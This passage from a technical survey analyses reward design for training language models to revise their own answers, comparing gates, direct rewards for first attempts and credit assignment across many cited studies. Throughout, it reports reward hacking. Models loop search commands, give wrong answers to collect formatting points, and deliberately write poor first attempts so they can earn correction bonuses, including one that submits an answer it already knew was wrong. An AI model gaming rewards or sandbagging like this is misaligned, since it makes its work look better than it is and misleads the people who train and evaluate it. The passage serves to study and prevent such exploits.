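One solution is to give a different reward while the gate is shut. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains models to predict past events, such as court rulings, using only information from before a cutoff date. A claim that relies on later information counts as a leak. If any answer in a group contains a leak, every answer in that group receives exp(−0.5·n), where n is its own number of leaks (1 for no leaks, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two). The reward switches to the quality of the prediction only when no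 answer in the group contains a leak. As the model learns to avoid leaks, more groups pass the gate, so no one has to schedule the change. Across three tasks and two models, leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

The same structure could work for first steps. If any first step in a group falls below the threshold, the reward for that group is r1. Otherwise, the reward is the improvement. Unlike a group gate that gives no reward below the threshold, this one pushes the first step back up. The policy would still settle near the threshold, because r1 has a weight of +1 below it and −1 above it.

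However, requiring every sample to pass is strict. If each first step has a 90% chance of clearing the threshold, all 16 clear it in only 19% of groups. On prompts where the policy rarely reaches the threshold, the reward would train the first step but almost never the revision, which is still better than training neither.

### Published relatives

No published system appears to gate an improvement bonus on first-step quality alone, and no published ablation isolates the effect of such a gate. Several designs come close, and comparing them shows which features matter.

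Mehrab and colleagues' reward for object parts has a similar effect through its outside reference, SAM3's score. The formula multiplies that score by an adjustable factor before the comparison, so a designer could tune this factor much like a threshold. But a final box that beats the reference still gets a bonus when the first box was weak, whereas a hard gate would give none. The reference therefore keeps some learning signal on hard queries where a gate would remove it.

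*Tev* (2026) divides long tasks for AI agents into checkable pieces of work, some of which are prerequisites for others. Each piece earns credit equal to the lowest score among its own and those of all its prerequisites. If a first piece scores 0.3 and a second piece that depends on it scores 0.9, the second earns only 0.3 in credit. Raising the first score can never lower the total, so the policy gains nothing by weakening the first piece.

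This protection comes from capping the later score, and capping the improvement instead would not work as well. If the bonus were the smaller of r1 and r2 − r1, with r2 fixed at 0.9, it would peak at r1 = 0.45, as it does with the simplest smooth gate.

In *QA-LIGN* (2025), a model writes a draft, reflects on it and revises it, and the draft and revision are each scored with gates. A serious violation, such as harmful content, sets the score for that category to −1 and caps the answer's total. The reward is the sum of the draft's score r1, the revision's score r2 and an improvement bonus of α·(r2 − r1). The bonus itself has no gate, so the net weight on the draft's score is 1 − α whenever the revision is better. If α is above 1 and the model can reliably fix a violation, an unsafe draft raises the total reward. The gates also increase the largest possible bonus, because they lower the scores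 of bad drafts.

*Dr. Free* (2026) trains a model to write questions that require several searches. It rewards a question when the full evidence makes the answer more likely than a shortcut does. The reward includes this difference only if the question has the right format and passes a check that the evidence supports its answer. This gate keeps out invalid questions, but it doesn't set a minimum for the shortcut's score, which is subtracted.

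### Gates on the final outcome

Most published gates are *outcome gates*, which give secondary rewards, such as points for correct formatting or useful searches, only if the episode's final result is good enough. Studies of these gates provide evidence about gating in general, including what happens when a designer removes the gate or makes it too strict.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix software problems over up to 15 turns. The outcome reward was 10 for a working fix, 0 for a fix that failed the tests, −1 for submitting no changes and −2 for never submitting. The model could also earn up to 0.4 per turn for using the right format, running a tool successfully and choosing a suitable tool.

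With these values, a model that runs valid commands for all 15 turns and never submits can net 4 points (6 earned, 2 lost), while one that submits a failed fix after five turns nets about 2. When the researchers simply added the rewards together, the model learned to repeat a text-search command until it ran out of turns. Their gate gives the turn rewards only if the model submits an actual change.

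The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, averaged over three random seeds. An episode counts as completed if the model submitted something.

| Training | Completed | Changed the code | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| No gate, 25 steps | 19.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| No gate, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gate, 25 steps | 67.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
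| Gate, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gate, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse, but the model didn't get better at fixing software. At 75 steps, about 71% of its episodes ended with an empty submission. An empty submission doesn't open the gate, but it scores −1 instead of the −2 for never submitting. Much of the rise in completion could therefore come from this one-point difference, which the turn rewards had outweighed when there was no gate.

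Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold. At −2, the gate never shuts, and both completion and code changes fell to zero after 75 steps. At 10, only a working fix opens the gate. The model almost never produced one, so it received almost no turn rewards, and both measures improved more slowly than at −1. The useful thresholds lay between these extremes, at a level the model reached only some of the time.

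Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure in a model trained to answer questions by searching. Its reward added two scores, one for the answer's overlap with the correct answer (F1) and one for grounding the answer in retrieved text, and subtracted penalties for excessive searching, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302 and, with the maximum output length doubled, collapsed again at step 1,416.

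Verma then multiplied all the secondary terms by a smooth gate, F1·σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking.

In the ablations, training on F1 alone collapsed. A version with the secondary terms but no gate did not collapse, but it performed worse than the gated version. Verma concludes that gating did more to improve the quality of training than to prevent collapse. A gate with a fixed weight performed worst among the variants that changed the reward's structure. Tests that removed individual terms were incomplete: one ran out of memory, another was paused and a third had not started.

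Verma prefers a smooth gate, which gives nearly right answers some credit, so samples that all miss a perfect score can still be ranked. This is a better argument for the gate than one of Verma's reasons, that it keeps the reward differentiable, because a policy gradient never differentiates the reward. But Verma's gate also switches off the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so repeating the same search many times doesn't lower the reward.

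Verma also warns that a gate that is nearly always shut recreates the problem of having no reward to learn from. To prevent this, Verma suggests supervised training beforehand, partial credit, and starting with easier tasks, all of which would also help with a first-step gate.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested the gate more directly. They trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better, using search tools to check facts. It earned extra reward for choosing the right tools, but only if its verdict was correct. When they removed this gate and gave the tool reward regardless of the verdict, the model searched excessively. When they removed the tool reward altogether, the model mostly stopped searching and its judgments got worse.

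Models exploit other secondary rewards in the same way. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *QuarkMedSearch* that medical search models gave wrong answers just to earn points for formatting. Their stricter reward gives 1.0 for a correct, well-formatted answer, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format and 0 for anything else. In *Video-MTR* (2025), a model answering questions about long videos learned to keep retrieving frames when the reward for retrieval didn't depend on a correct answer.

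A reward can still improve a model a good deal when an outcome gate limits it to correct answers. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives correct answers an extra reward for mentioning the people, places and works that link the question to the answer. Wrong answers don't get this reward, because a model could otherwise earn it by listing names. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the extra reward raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average over five tests of long-text reasoning from 53.7 to 59.0, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 62.3 to 63.7.

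### Why an outcome gate leaves the exploit in place

An outcome gate checks the end of an episode, so a policy that deliberately starts badly can still pass it by recovering and giving a good final answer. A first-step gate checks the beginning of the episode.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) provides a compact formula for outcome gates. With P for the trusted reward, A for the secondary one and λ for its weight, the total is

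P · (1 + λ·A) / (1 + λ)

The secondary reward can't raise the total when P is zero. But if P is the correctness of the final answer, A is the truncated improvement, and λ is 1, two right answers earn 0.5, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1. A deliberate mistake in the first answer therefore doubles the reward even though the gate works as designed.

With right-or-wrong scores, an outcome gate on a truncated improvement term has no effect, because the improvement is positive only when the final answer is right. With graded scores, the gate removes the bonus for poor recoveries, such as going from 0.1 to 0.4, but a policy that can reliably reach 0.9 keeps its full bonus.

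*Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) includes a comparison with the first step in a reward that is gated on the outcome. It trains a model to locate items on a computer screen by zooming in on parts of the image. The zooming reward is based on the best overlap with the target, minus 0.2 if the last view overlaps less than the first. A model can avoid this penalty by starting with a poor view, as long as it finds a good one later. The incentive to do so is limited to 0.2, and a loose first view is often a sensible way to search, so a low first overlap would not by itself show that the model is exploiting the reward.

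The formula for outcome gates does protect the first step if P is the first score instead of the final one. With λ = 1, the total becomes half of

r1 + r1 · max(0, r2 − r1)

This is the smooth gate with a direct reward for the first step, weighted at 1. If the final score is 0.9 whatever the first step scores, an honest first step of 0.9 gets the highest reward for any λ up to about 1.1. The final answer would need its own direct reward, since this formula gives no reward for a good final answer if the first step scored zero.

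## Paying for the first step itself

A policy gains from a weak first step because the reward subtracts r1. The simplest fix is to reward r1 directly, which offsets the subtraction. The size of this added reward is hard to choose because the policy can still gain from the exploit if it is small, but making it large enough to rule out the exploit also removes the extra reward for correcting a mistake.

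### The price of a full offset

Take an improvement term of size 1 and add a direct payment of γ for the first answer:

R = γ·r1 + (r2 − r1) = r2 − (1 − γ)·r1

By the break-even condition, a weak first answer raises this reward when s, the effect of a better first answer on the second, is below 1 − γ. If s is 0.6, any γ above 0.4 removes this gain. If the second answer is equally good whether or not the first was wrong, s is zero and the gain disappears only at γ = 1. The reward is then r2 alone, because r1 cancels out. It is no higher for repairing a mistake than for repeating a right answer, so it permits the coupling that Kumar and colleagues added their bonus to prevent.

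With right-or-wrong scores, an episode that repairs a wrong first answer earns 1, and an episode that repeats a right one earns γ. Repairing therefore earns 1 − γ more than repeating, which is also the amount the reward subtracts for a right first answer. As long as both answers share one total, any extra reward for fixing a mistake is an equal incentive to make the mistake first.

### CoCoS and the half offset

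CoCoS, a method from Cho and colleagues, trains code-writing models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write a program and then rewrite it without any feedback. Its reward, γ·r1 + (r2 − r1), combines the first program's score, weighted by γ, with the improvement from the first program to the second. Each score is the fraction of unit tests that the program passes. Cho and colleagues chose to reward the first program directly after SCoRe's KL penalty on the first answer made training collapse in models this small.

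Training used RLOO on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, with two sampled episodes per problem. Both programs in an episode received credit for its whole reward. The models had first been fine-tuned on other code, which taught them to produce programs that a test harness could run. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 9.0% of the MBPP test problems on its first attempt.

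Cho and colleagues compared four values of γ. They show training curves and describe the outcomes in words, but don't give final accuracies for each value. The table lists their descriptions next to the expected reward of a right first answer minus that of a wrong one, calculated from the formula.

| γ | Reward | Advantage of a right first answer if s = 0.76 | Same, if s = 0 | What Cho and colleagues saw |
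|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r2 − r1 | −0.24 | −1 | r1 often fell, widening the difference |
| 0.5 | r2 − 0.5·r1 | +0.26 | −0.5 | the setting they kept |
| 1 | r2 | +0.76 | 0 | attempts became coupled, no self-correction |
| 2 | r1 + r2 | +1.76 | +1 | unstable training |

The value 0.76 comes from the Qwen model trained with γ = 0.5. That model ended with a correct program in 96% of cases where its first program was correct and in 20% where the first was wrong. The other runs would have had their own values, so the table shows the direction of the incentives more reliably than their size.

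In all four rows, a right second answer earns one point more than a wrong one, and the r1 term is only a baseline for the second program. γ therefore acts only through the first answer. When γ is 0.5, getting the first program right is worth about a quarter as much as getting the second right. At 1 it is worth three quarters as much, and at 2 it is worth more than the second. This could explain why the half offset avoided coupling, since it leaves most of the training pressure on the revision.

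Cho and colleagues attribute the instability at γ = 2 to credit assignment, because a high total doesn't show which program earned it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the total is also ambiguous at the other settings, and r1 + r2 is an ordinary reward that gives one point for each right answer.

### What CoCoS achieved

The main comparison is with Turn-RL, a baseline that uses the same reward but samples the first programs in advance and trains only the second. These are accuracies on the 500 MBPP test problems.

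| Model | Method | First answer | Final answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Turn-RL | 46.4% | 48.6% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | CoCoS | 45.0% | 54.2% | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Turn-RL | 16.6% | 16.4% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CoCoS | 57.2% | 59.4% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Turn-RL | 36.4% | 55.4% | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | CoCoS | 48.2% | 60.4% | 12.2 |

On Qwen, CoCoS was 1.4 points (seven problems) less accurate on the first answer but 5.6 points more accurate on the final one. On the other two models, it was more accurate on both answers. The DeepSeek rows show why a large gain between attempts is a poor measure of success. Turn-RL improved more between its answers only because its first answers were much less accurate.

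Part of the benefit came from grading programs by the share of tests they pass. When Cho and colleagues scored programs only as right or wrong, the Qwen model had the same first-answer accuracy, 45.0%, but its final accuracy was 51.2% instead of 54.2%. The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar problems. On HumanEval, the Qwen model trained with CoCoS went from 29.3% to 32.3%, a gain of five problems out of 164.

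None of these figures suggests that the models were sandbagging their first programs. But the study has no baseline trained by reinforcement learning on single attempts at the same problems, so a modest loss of first-answer accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

### Why a net weight of −0.5 held

With γ at 0.5, the first score still has a net weight of −0.5. Training could still work because these models were bad at fixing their mistakes. The Qwen model's average reward was 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46 after a correct first program and 0.20 after a wrong one. The same calculation on MBPP gives an s of 0.89 for Llama and 0.73 for DeepSeek-Coder, both well above the threshold of 0.5.

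The margin was even wider at the start of training. The fine-tuned Qwen model kept all of its right programs and repaired only about 1% of its wrong ones, so s was close to 1. The model tended to copy its first program, a habit CoCoS was meant to correct, so a bad first program lowered the expected reward because the second program repeated its faults.

These estimates come from ordinary mistakes, and a model that withheld a program it could write would have a much lower s. But a policy gradient averages over all the wrong first programs the policy samples. In a small model, most of those are real failures it can't repair, so the average update still favours getting the first program right. The exploit would emerge only if the policy learned to make avoidable mistakes in particular.

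The protection therefore depends on the model being bad at repairing wrong programs. If a correct first program leads to a correct final one 96% of the time, the half offset fails once the model repairs more than 46% of its wrong programs. The best of the three models repaired 25%. A designer who reuses γ = 0.5 on a more capable model should measure the repair rate during training and raise γ as that rate rises, even though this reduces the reward for revision.

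Two details of CoCoS add to the risk. Cho and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward, and that reward subtracts half of r1, so the choice could favour a checkpoint that is worse on both answers, as it could in SCoRe. The general formula, which allows more than two answers, also moves the problem to later steps. For three answers and γ = 0.5 it becomes

R = r3 − 0.5·r2 − 0.25·r1

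The first answer's negative weight shrinks, but the second answer now has a weight of −0.5. Cho and colleagues trained only on two-answer episodes, so they didn't test this.

### Direct pay in a controlled comparison

The clearest measurement of what direct pay buys comes from Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*. Their 7-billion-parameter model sees a picture of a chart and writes code to reproduce it. It then receives either its own rendered chart or an error message, and writes the code again. The reward is

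R = r2 + γ·r1 + η·(1 if r2 > r1, otherwise 0)

The last term is a fixed bonus for any improvement, however small. All three runs below used GRPO with one reward for the whole episode. Scores are out of 100 and measure how well the chart's type, layout, text and colours match the original.

| Reward | First program runs | First chart | Final chart | Same code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final chart only | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 46.9% |
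| Final chart + 0.1 bonus | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 0.3% |
| Final chart + 0.1 bonus + 0.5·r1 | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 55.6% |

A bonus of only 0.1 for improvement cut the score of the first attempts by 15 points. Tang and colleagues describe the model as "intentionally producing extremely poor first-turn outputs". The second attempt beat the first on 87.5% of the charts, which would look like excellent self-correction to anyone who didn't check the first attempts. The final charts were barely better than those made without the bonus.

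Adding half a point of direct reward raised the first chart's quality above its level in the run without a bonus, but it also brought back the coupling. The model repeated its code on more than half of the charts, improved 2.2% of them and made another 2.2% worse.

Rewarding the first step directly probably didn't remove the exploit altogether. Because the bonus is the same for any improvement, a model could lower its first score by 0.02, lose 0.01 in direct reward, and gain 0.1 for restoring the score. In training, the model learned the crude version of the exploit, in which a third of the first programs didn't run, but not this subtle one. With the direct reward, a first program that crashes loses roughly 0.4, about four times the bonus, so the crude version no longer raises the total reward. A small slip that the model can reliably reverse is presumably much harder to discover by sampling.

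Coupling can also return in a model that has already learned to revise. Tang and colleagues trained a model first on only its second attempts, then on both attempts. When the second stage rewarded only the final chart, the model repeated its code 21.6% of the time and reached a final score of 86.0. When that stage also included the bonus and the direct reward for the first attempt, the model repeated its code 81.1% of the time and reached 83.5. The comparison changed both terms at once, but the direct reward is the likelier cause because the bonus by itself would hardly encourage repetition.

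### PAG and the unpaid first answer

The first answer can need its own reward even when the reward design does not subtract its score. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model that answers a mathematics problem, then checks its answer and ends with the verdict "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". The model writes a new answer only if its verdict is "The answer is wrong". During training, each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right, and each verdict earns 1 if it is accurate.

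PAG trains with PPO and credits each output only with its own reward. This avoids the conflict in CoCoS, because the first answer keeps its full reward even when the revision earns a bonus. PAG adds a bonus of α·(r2 − r1), with α = 1, to the second answer's reward.

On the 500 MATH test problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 62.2% on its first answer and 65.2% on its final one. Training on single attempts gave 61.6% and 62.4%. Removing the improvement bonus lowered the final score only to 64.7%, and raising its multiplier to 5 or 10 brought no further improvement. The verdict that decides whether to revise mattered more. When the model had to revise every time, it soon stopped changing its answers, although the reward was otherwise the same.

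In one ablation, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues removed the first answer's reward and instead gave it credit for the verdict that followed. The model began to produce arbitrary first answers, and its verifier called almost everything wrong. Final accuracy still rose normally because the model solved the problems in its revisions. According to the published explanation, the verifier's recall on wrong answers fell to zero. That can't be right, since a verifier that calls almost everything wrong catches almost all wrong answers. The figure probably refers to recall on correct answers.

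A nonsense first answer earned more reward because it is easy to judge correctly. The fully trained verifier was accurate on 81.7% of the model's answers. At that rate, an honest first answer would earn 0.82 through the verdict, and an obviously wrong one would earn 1. In the break-even condition, s is negative because a worse first step directly raises the later score. Restoring the first answer's own reward reverses the ranking. An honest attempt then earns about 1.44 (0.62 for the answer plus 0.82 for the verdict), while nonsense still earns 1.

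A second ablation rewarded only the last output of the episode, whether a verdict or an answer, and passed the credit back to everything before it. The verifier came to approve everything, with its recall going to 1 on correct answers and 0 on wrong ones. First-answer accuracy on the training problems kept rising, and final accuracy became identical to it because the model never revised. This is another form of the familiar coupling, in which the model improves its first answer and keeps it. A verifier that could tell right from wrong would have received more reward, since revision sometimes rescues a wrong answer. But the untrained model judged only 30% of its answers accurately, so approving everything was a much easier way to raise the reward.

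Rewarding every output isn't enough if earlier outputs also get credit for later rewards. When the researchers kept all the rewards but let earlier turns get credit for later ones, the verifier called every answer wrong, because that verdict gives the model another chance to earn a point. Suppose a revision succeeds with probability 0.9 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. Ignoring the bonus, a verifier that shares in the revision's reward earns more on average by saying "wrong" unless it is at least 93% sure the answer is right.

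Separate credit has a drawback too. *Learning to Correct* (2026) compares the two approaches on mathematics and maze problems where the model gets another attempt after a failure. With one reward per episode, a success on the second attempt also reinforced the wrong first answer. Scoring each attempt against other samples of the same attempt removed that effect and raised first-attempt success, but it shifted training towards the first attempt. Recalibrating the weights on the two attempts gave the best correction on the second.

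### Kevin's summed scores

Another way to reward the first step is to add later scores to its own instead of subtracting anything. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) did this in *Kevin*, training a 32-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. The model writes a kernel, receives error messages or timings, and tries again. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speedup over the standard PyTorch version, and an incorrect one scores zero.

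Each turn is credited with its own score and a discounted sum of those that follow. With four turns and a discount factor of 0.4, the first turn receives

r1 + 0.4·r2 + 0.16·r3 + 0.064·r4

The net weight on the first step is +1. If every kernel scores 1, the first turn receives 1.62. If the first kernel fails and the rest score 1, it receives 0.62. A weak first kernel therefore lowers the reward unless it leads to better kernels later, and those would have to improve by an average of 1.6 times what the first one lost to make up the difference. Baronio and colleagues want to reward that case, because a slow or even broken kernel can be a step towards a fast one.

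They compared this sum with a reward based on the highest discounted score from the current turn onwards. Under that reward, the first kernel's own score may not count. For example, with a discount factor of 0.8, a first kernel that scores 0.9 and is followed by one that scores 1.3 gets a reward of 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, and it would get the same reward if it scored zero. The sum with a factor of 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns, although its first kernels were slower and less often correct than those from the other versions.

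The final model shows a similar pattern when compared with a model trained on single attempts. Each configuration below generated 128 kernels for each of 100 new tasks. The figures are the average speedup of the best kernel per task, with tasks that had no correct kernel counted as zero, and the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel.

| Turns per attempt | Kevin | Single-turn training |
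|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65x, 76% | 0.70x, 73% |
| 4 | 1.02x, 83% | 0.81x, 79% |
| 8 | 1.10x, 82% | 0.85x, 82% |

Kevin's first kernels were slightly slower, but it solved slightly more tasks with them, and by the eighth turn it was ahead by 0.25x. The first-turn slowdown is small enough to be noise, given one training run of each kind, and it doesn't look like a deliberately weak first step. Only a quarter of Kevin's training samples were first turns, which could by itself explain a small lag.

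Summing scores does not necessarily weaken the first step, either. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) trained a model on up to three turns with no discounting, and its first kernels were better than those from single-turn training. Removing the later scores from the first turn's reward made those kernels substantially worse. The paper's explanation is that every revision builds on the first kernel, so a good one helps in every later turn.

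Designers sometimes choose the discount factor to protect the first turn. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) uses 0.6 over three turns to encourage early success, which puts 51% of the weight on the first score. By the same calculation, Kevin's first score carries 62% of the weight and Dr. Kernel's carries 33%. But Dr. Kernel reported the better effect on first turns, so this share is a poor guide to how well training will preserve first-turn performance. The projects also differ in much else, including their models and training algorithms.

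If users will mostly see the first attempt, a designer can anchor the reward there. *MusaCoder* (2026), another system for writing GPU kernels, uses

R = α·r1 + (1 − α)·(best score in the episode) + a bonus for early success

The stated reason is that rewarding only the final or best kernel would encourage weak first attempts followed by heavy repair. Such a reward doesn't itself favour a weak start, but it doesn't penalize one when the model can recover. The weight α adds that penalty. With scores from 0 to 1 and α at 0.7, ignoring the bonus, an immediate success receives a reward of 1 and a failure followed by a success receives 0.3. MusaCoder's multi-turn stage then applies its updates mainly to the first attempt's tokens, using the revisions to identify promising first attempts. This protects the quality of the first kernel but does less to develop repair skills, which the system trains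 separately by giving the model some of its failed kernels to fix.

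## Training later steps while the first is held in place

An improvement term can train the policy to write weak first answers only if it affects the advantage on the first answer's tokens, or if nothing keeps that answer from drifting. To prevent this, a designer can penalize changes to the first answer, give every revision in a group the same first answer, or credit each step only with its own reward. The policy then doesn't learn to lower the first answer's reward, r1, even if the overall reward still subtracts it.

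### Penalizing changes to the first answer

SCoRe's opening stage uses a strong KL penalty on the first attempt. Kumar and colleagues maximize the average of

r2 − β2 · KL(policy's first answer ‖ base model's first answer)

The weight β2 was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. An ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 also applied to both answers throughout training.

The strong penalty in SCoRe's opening stage keeps the two attempts from changing together. If the first answer has to stay as the base model would write it, the policy can raise r2 only by writing a second answer that differs from the first. The penalty was not there to block the exploit, since the opening stage has no improvement bonus and nothing in its reward favours a weak first answer. Cho and colleagues describe the strong penalty as SCoRe's defence against degraded first answers, but SCoRe doesn't add the bonus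 until the next stage, when only the ordinary penalty remains.

On MATH, leaving out the opening stage halved the accuracy gain from the first attempt to the second but barely changed first-attempt accuracy, so this ablation is evidence about coupling, not about weak first answers. The opening stage also needs to be followed by reinforcement learning. When Kumar and colleagues instead fine-tuned the checkpoint from that stage on successful revisions, final-answer accuracy was only 58.4%, compared with 64.4% for full SCoRe.

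Could the same penalty stop the exploit if the first answer did share in an improvement bonus? The policy that maximizes a reward minus a KL penalty has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(reward/β). If a wrong first answer brings an extra reward of g, then

odds of a wrong first answer = reference model's odds × exp(g/β)

If the reference model gets a question right 90% of the time and g is 1, the best policy answers wrongly more than 99.9% of the time with β at 0.1, 86% with β at 0.25, 23% with β at 1, and 12% with β at 5. A penalty that reliably protects the first answer therefore has to be several times as large as the reward for weakening it, and at that strength the first answer can hardly improve either. Real training may stop well short of the best policy, so a weaker penalty could still delay the exploit.

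### A collapse in small models

Cho and colleagues tried SCoRe's first stage on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The divergence of the first answer from the reference model exploded, the reward for the second answer fell to zero, and training collapsed. Training the same model with β2 set to zero did not collapse.

They blame the model's habit of copying, since nearly all its wrong second programs were near-copies of the first. The reward pushes the policy to change its second program, while the penalty discourages changes to the first. If the two programs are nearly identical, these pressures conflict, and the penalty also constrains the revision.

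To test this, they fine-tuned a version of Qwen to revise. They trained it on pairs of programs, the first written by Qwen and the second by Gemini, and deliberately overfitted it to the MBPP tasks used for the reinforcement learning. This version trained without collapsing even at a β2 of 0.25.

The result fits the explanation, but the fine-tuning changed more than the tendency to copy. A model overfitted to the training problems presumably also solves more of them, which gives it more reward to learn from. Results from Llama-3.2-1B suggest that scarce reward matters. In 99% of the cases where its second program was wrong, the model had left the first unchanged. It collapsed quickly with the penalty, but eventually collapsed without it too. Cho and colleagues suspect that the cause is the all-or-nothing scoring in these runs, under which a weak model almost never receives any reward.

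A model that never moved from its starting point would score better on the objective than the collapsed policy, because it would incur no penalty and keep the reward it already earned, while the collapsed policy gets zero reward and an enormous penalty. The collapse was therefore a failure of optimization. Smaller updates might have avoided it, as might adapting the penalty coefficient β2 during training, which Kumar and colleagues mention as an option. SCoRe has also worked on models other than Gemini. Abbasloo and Cheng used it to train open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and both gave better first answers after training than before.

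### One first answer, several revisions

Tang and colleagues hold the first step in place by sampling it only once. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for MM-ReCoder, their chart-drawing model, the policy writes one program for a chart, then eight separate revisions of it. GRPO compares the revisions with one another and trains the policy only on their tokens.

The algebra shows what happens to an improvement term in such a group. Let revision i score r2ᵢ, and use the general reward from before, with direct payments a and b and an improvement term of size c:

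Rᵢ = a·r1 + b·r2ᵢ + c·(r2ᵢ − r1) = (b + c)·r2ᵢ + (a − c)·r1

Every revision has the same r1, so subtracting the group's average removes it:

Rᵢ − mean(R) = (b + c)·(r2ᵢ − mean(r2))

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is (b + c)·std(r2), and the weights cancel as well:

advantage = (r2ᵢ − mean(r2)) / std(r2)

Suppose four revisions score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Changing the first program's score from 0.2 to 0.7, or the bonus multiplier from zero to 10, doesn't change these advantages, so a plain improvement term neither harms nor helps here.

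The subtraction does not fully cancel the first program's score when the reward has a kink, as max(0, r2 − r1) does at zero. If the first program scored 0.6, the same revisions earn 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 under this reward, so the policy no longer learns to prefer the second revision to the first. Even then, the policy cannot gain from a weak first program, because the update excludes that program's tokens.

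Sharing the first program across episodes also makes copying less rewarding. When each episode has its own first program, an episode that copies a good one unchanged can score higher than an episode that improves a bad one, and the update then reinforces copying. When the first program is shared, a copy earns a positive advantage only if it scores above the average of the other attempts to revise that program.

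Sampling the first program from the current policy matters too. Kumar and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a fixed set of first answers kept getting better at correcting those answers while getting worse at correcting its own. In MM-ReCoder, the first programs improve as the policy does, so the model has to keep learning to revise better programs.

The table compares training orders on ChartMimic, a benchmark in which models reproduce charts. None of these runs included an improvement bonus. Scores are out of 100.

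| Training | First chart | Final chart | Improved | Made worse | Same code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both turns | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Shared first turn | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first turn, twice as long | 82.3 | 84.8 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 12.3% |
| Shared first turn, then both turns | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Both turns, then shared first turn | 83.6 | 85.0 | 2.9% | 2.7% | 46.7% |
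| Single attempts, then both turns | 84.5 | 85.2 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 58.4% |

Sharing the first turn taught the model to revise, and training both turns afterwards mostly preserved that skill while raising both scores. The reverse order did not work. Tang and colleagues argue that training both turns first makes the model's outputs so uniform that it can no longer explore different revisions. They also tried using half the samples to train single attempts and half to train revisions of a shared first program, but that model repeated its code 63.0% of the time.

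### Reinforcing only the revision

Without sharing the first answer, a designer can get the same protection by excluding that answer's tokens from the update or crediting them only with r1. Standard GRPO does neither; *How Much, Then Where* (2026) describes it as "broadcasting one trajectory advantage across every turn and token".

Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, show how much this can matter. Their 8-billion-parameter vision-language model writes an answer, a marker that announces a correction, and a new answer, all in one output. They first trained it with a reward from earlier work:

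| First answer | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1.0 |
| right | right | 0.75 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |
| right | wrong | −0.25 |

The rewards in this table equal r2 − 0.25·r1. After about 200 training steps, the model began to give wrong first answers on purpose, in the sense that its reasoning had already reached the right one. In one question, the ratio of AB to AC is 2:5 and AC is 25 long. The model worked out that AB is 10, noted that this was option B, and submitted D. After the marker, it repeated the calculation and submitted B, for a reward of 1 instead of the 0.75 it would have received for two correct answers. Training became unstable, and the model's overall reasoning got worse.

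By the break-even condition, this reward favours a weak first answer only when a right first answer raises the chance of a right final one by less than 25 percentage points. Cho and colleagues' reward, r2 − 0.5·r1, is easier to exploit in theory, yet their small models showed no clear sign of exploiting it. The difference probably comes from the models. Theirs could rarely repair a wrong program, while a model that has already written out the correct solution can submit the wrong letter first without lowering its chance of a right final answer.

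Ding and colleagues then kept the reward but changed which tokens were trained. In the opening stage of their method, Octopus, they treat the first answer as fixed context, update only the tokens after the marker, and add a KL penalty on the first answer. They also recombine outputs to get more training examples. Eight outputs for one question give eight first answers and eight second answers, or 64 possible pairs, and the method trains on 16 of them, balanced between right and wrong final answers where possible. The gap in accuracy between the two answers widened steadily and the reward stayed stable. The exploit also widens this gap, so final accuracy is better evidence. Octopus averaged 71.7 on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.7 for ordinary training on correctness with the same number of samples.

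The next stage drops the KL penalty and also trains the first answer, but only in outputs where both answers are right or both are wrong. If the first answer is wrong and the final one is right, the update excludes the first answer's tokens, so the reward for the correction cannot reinforce the mistake.

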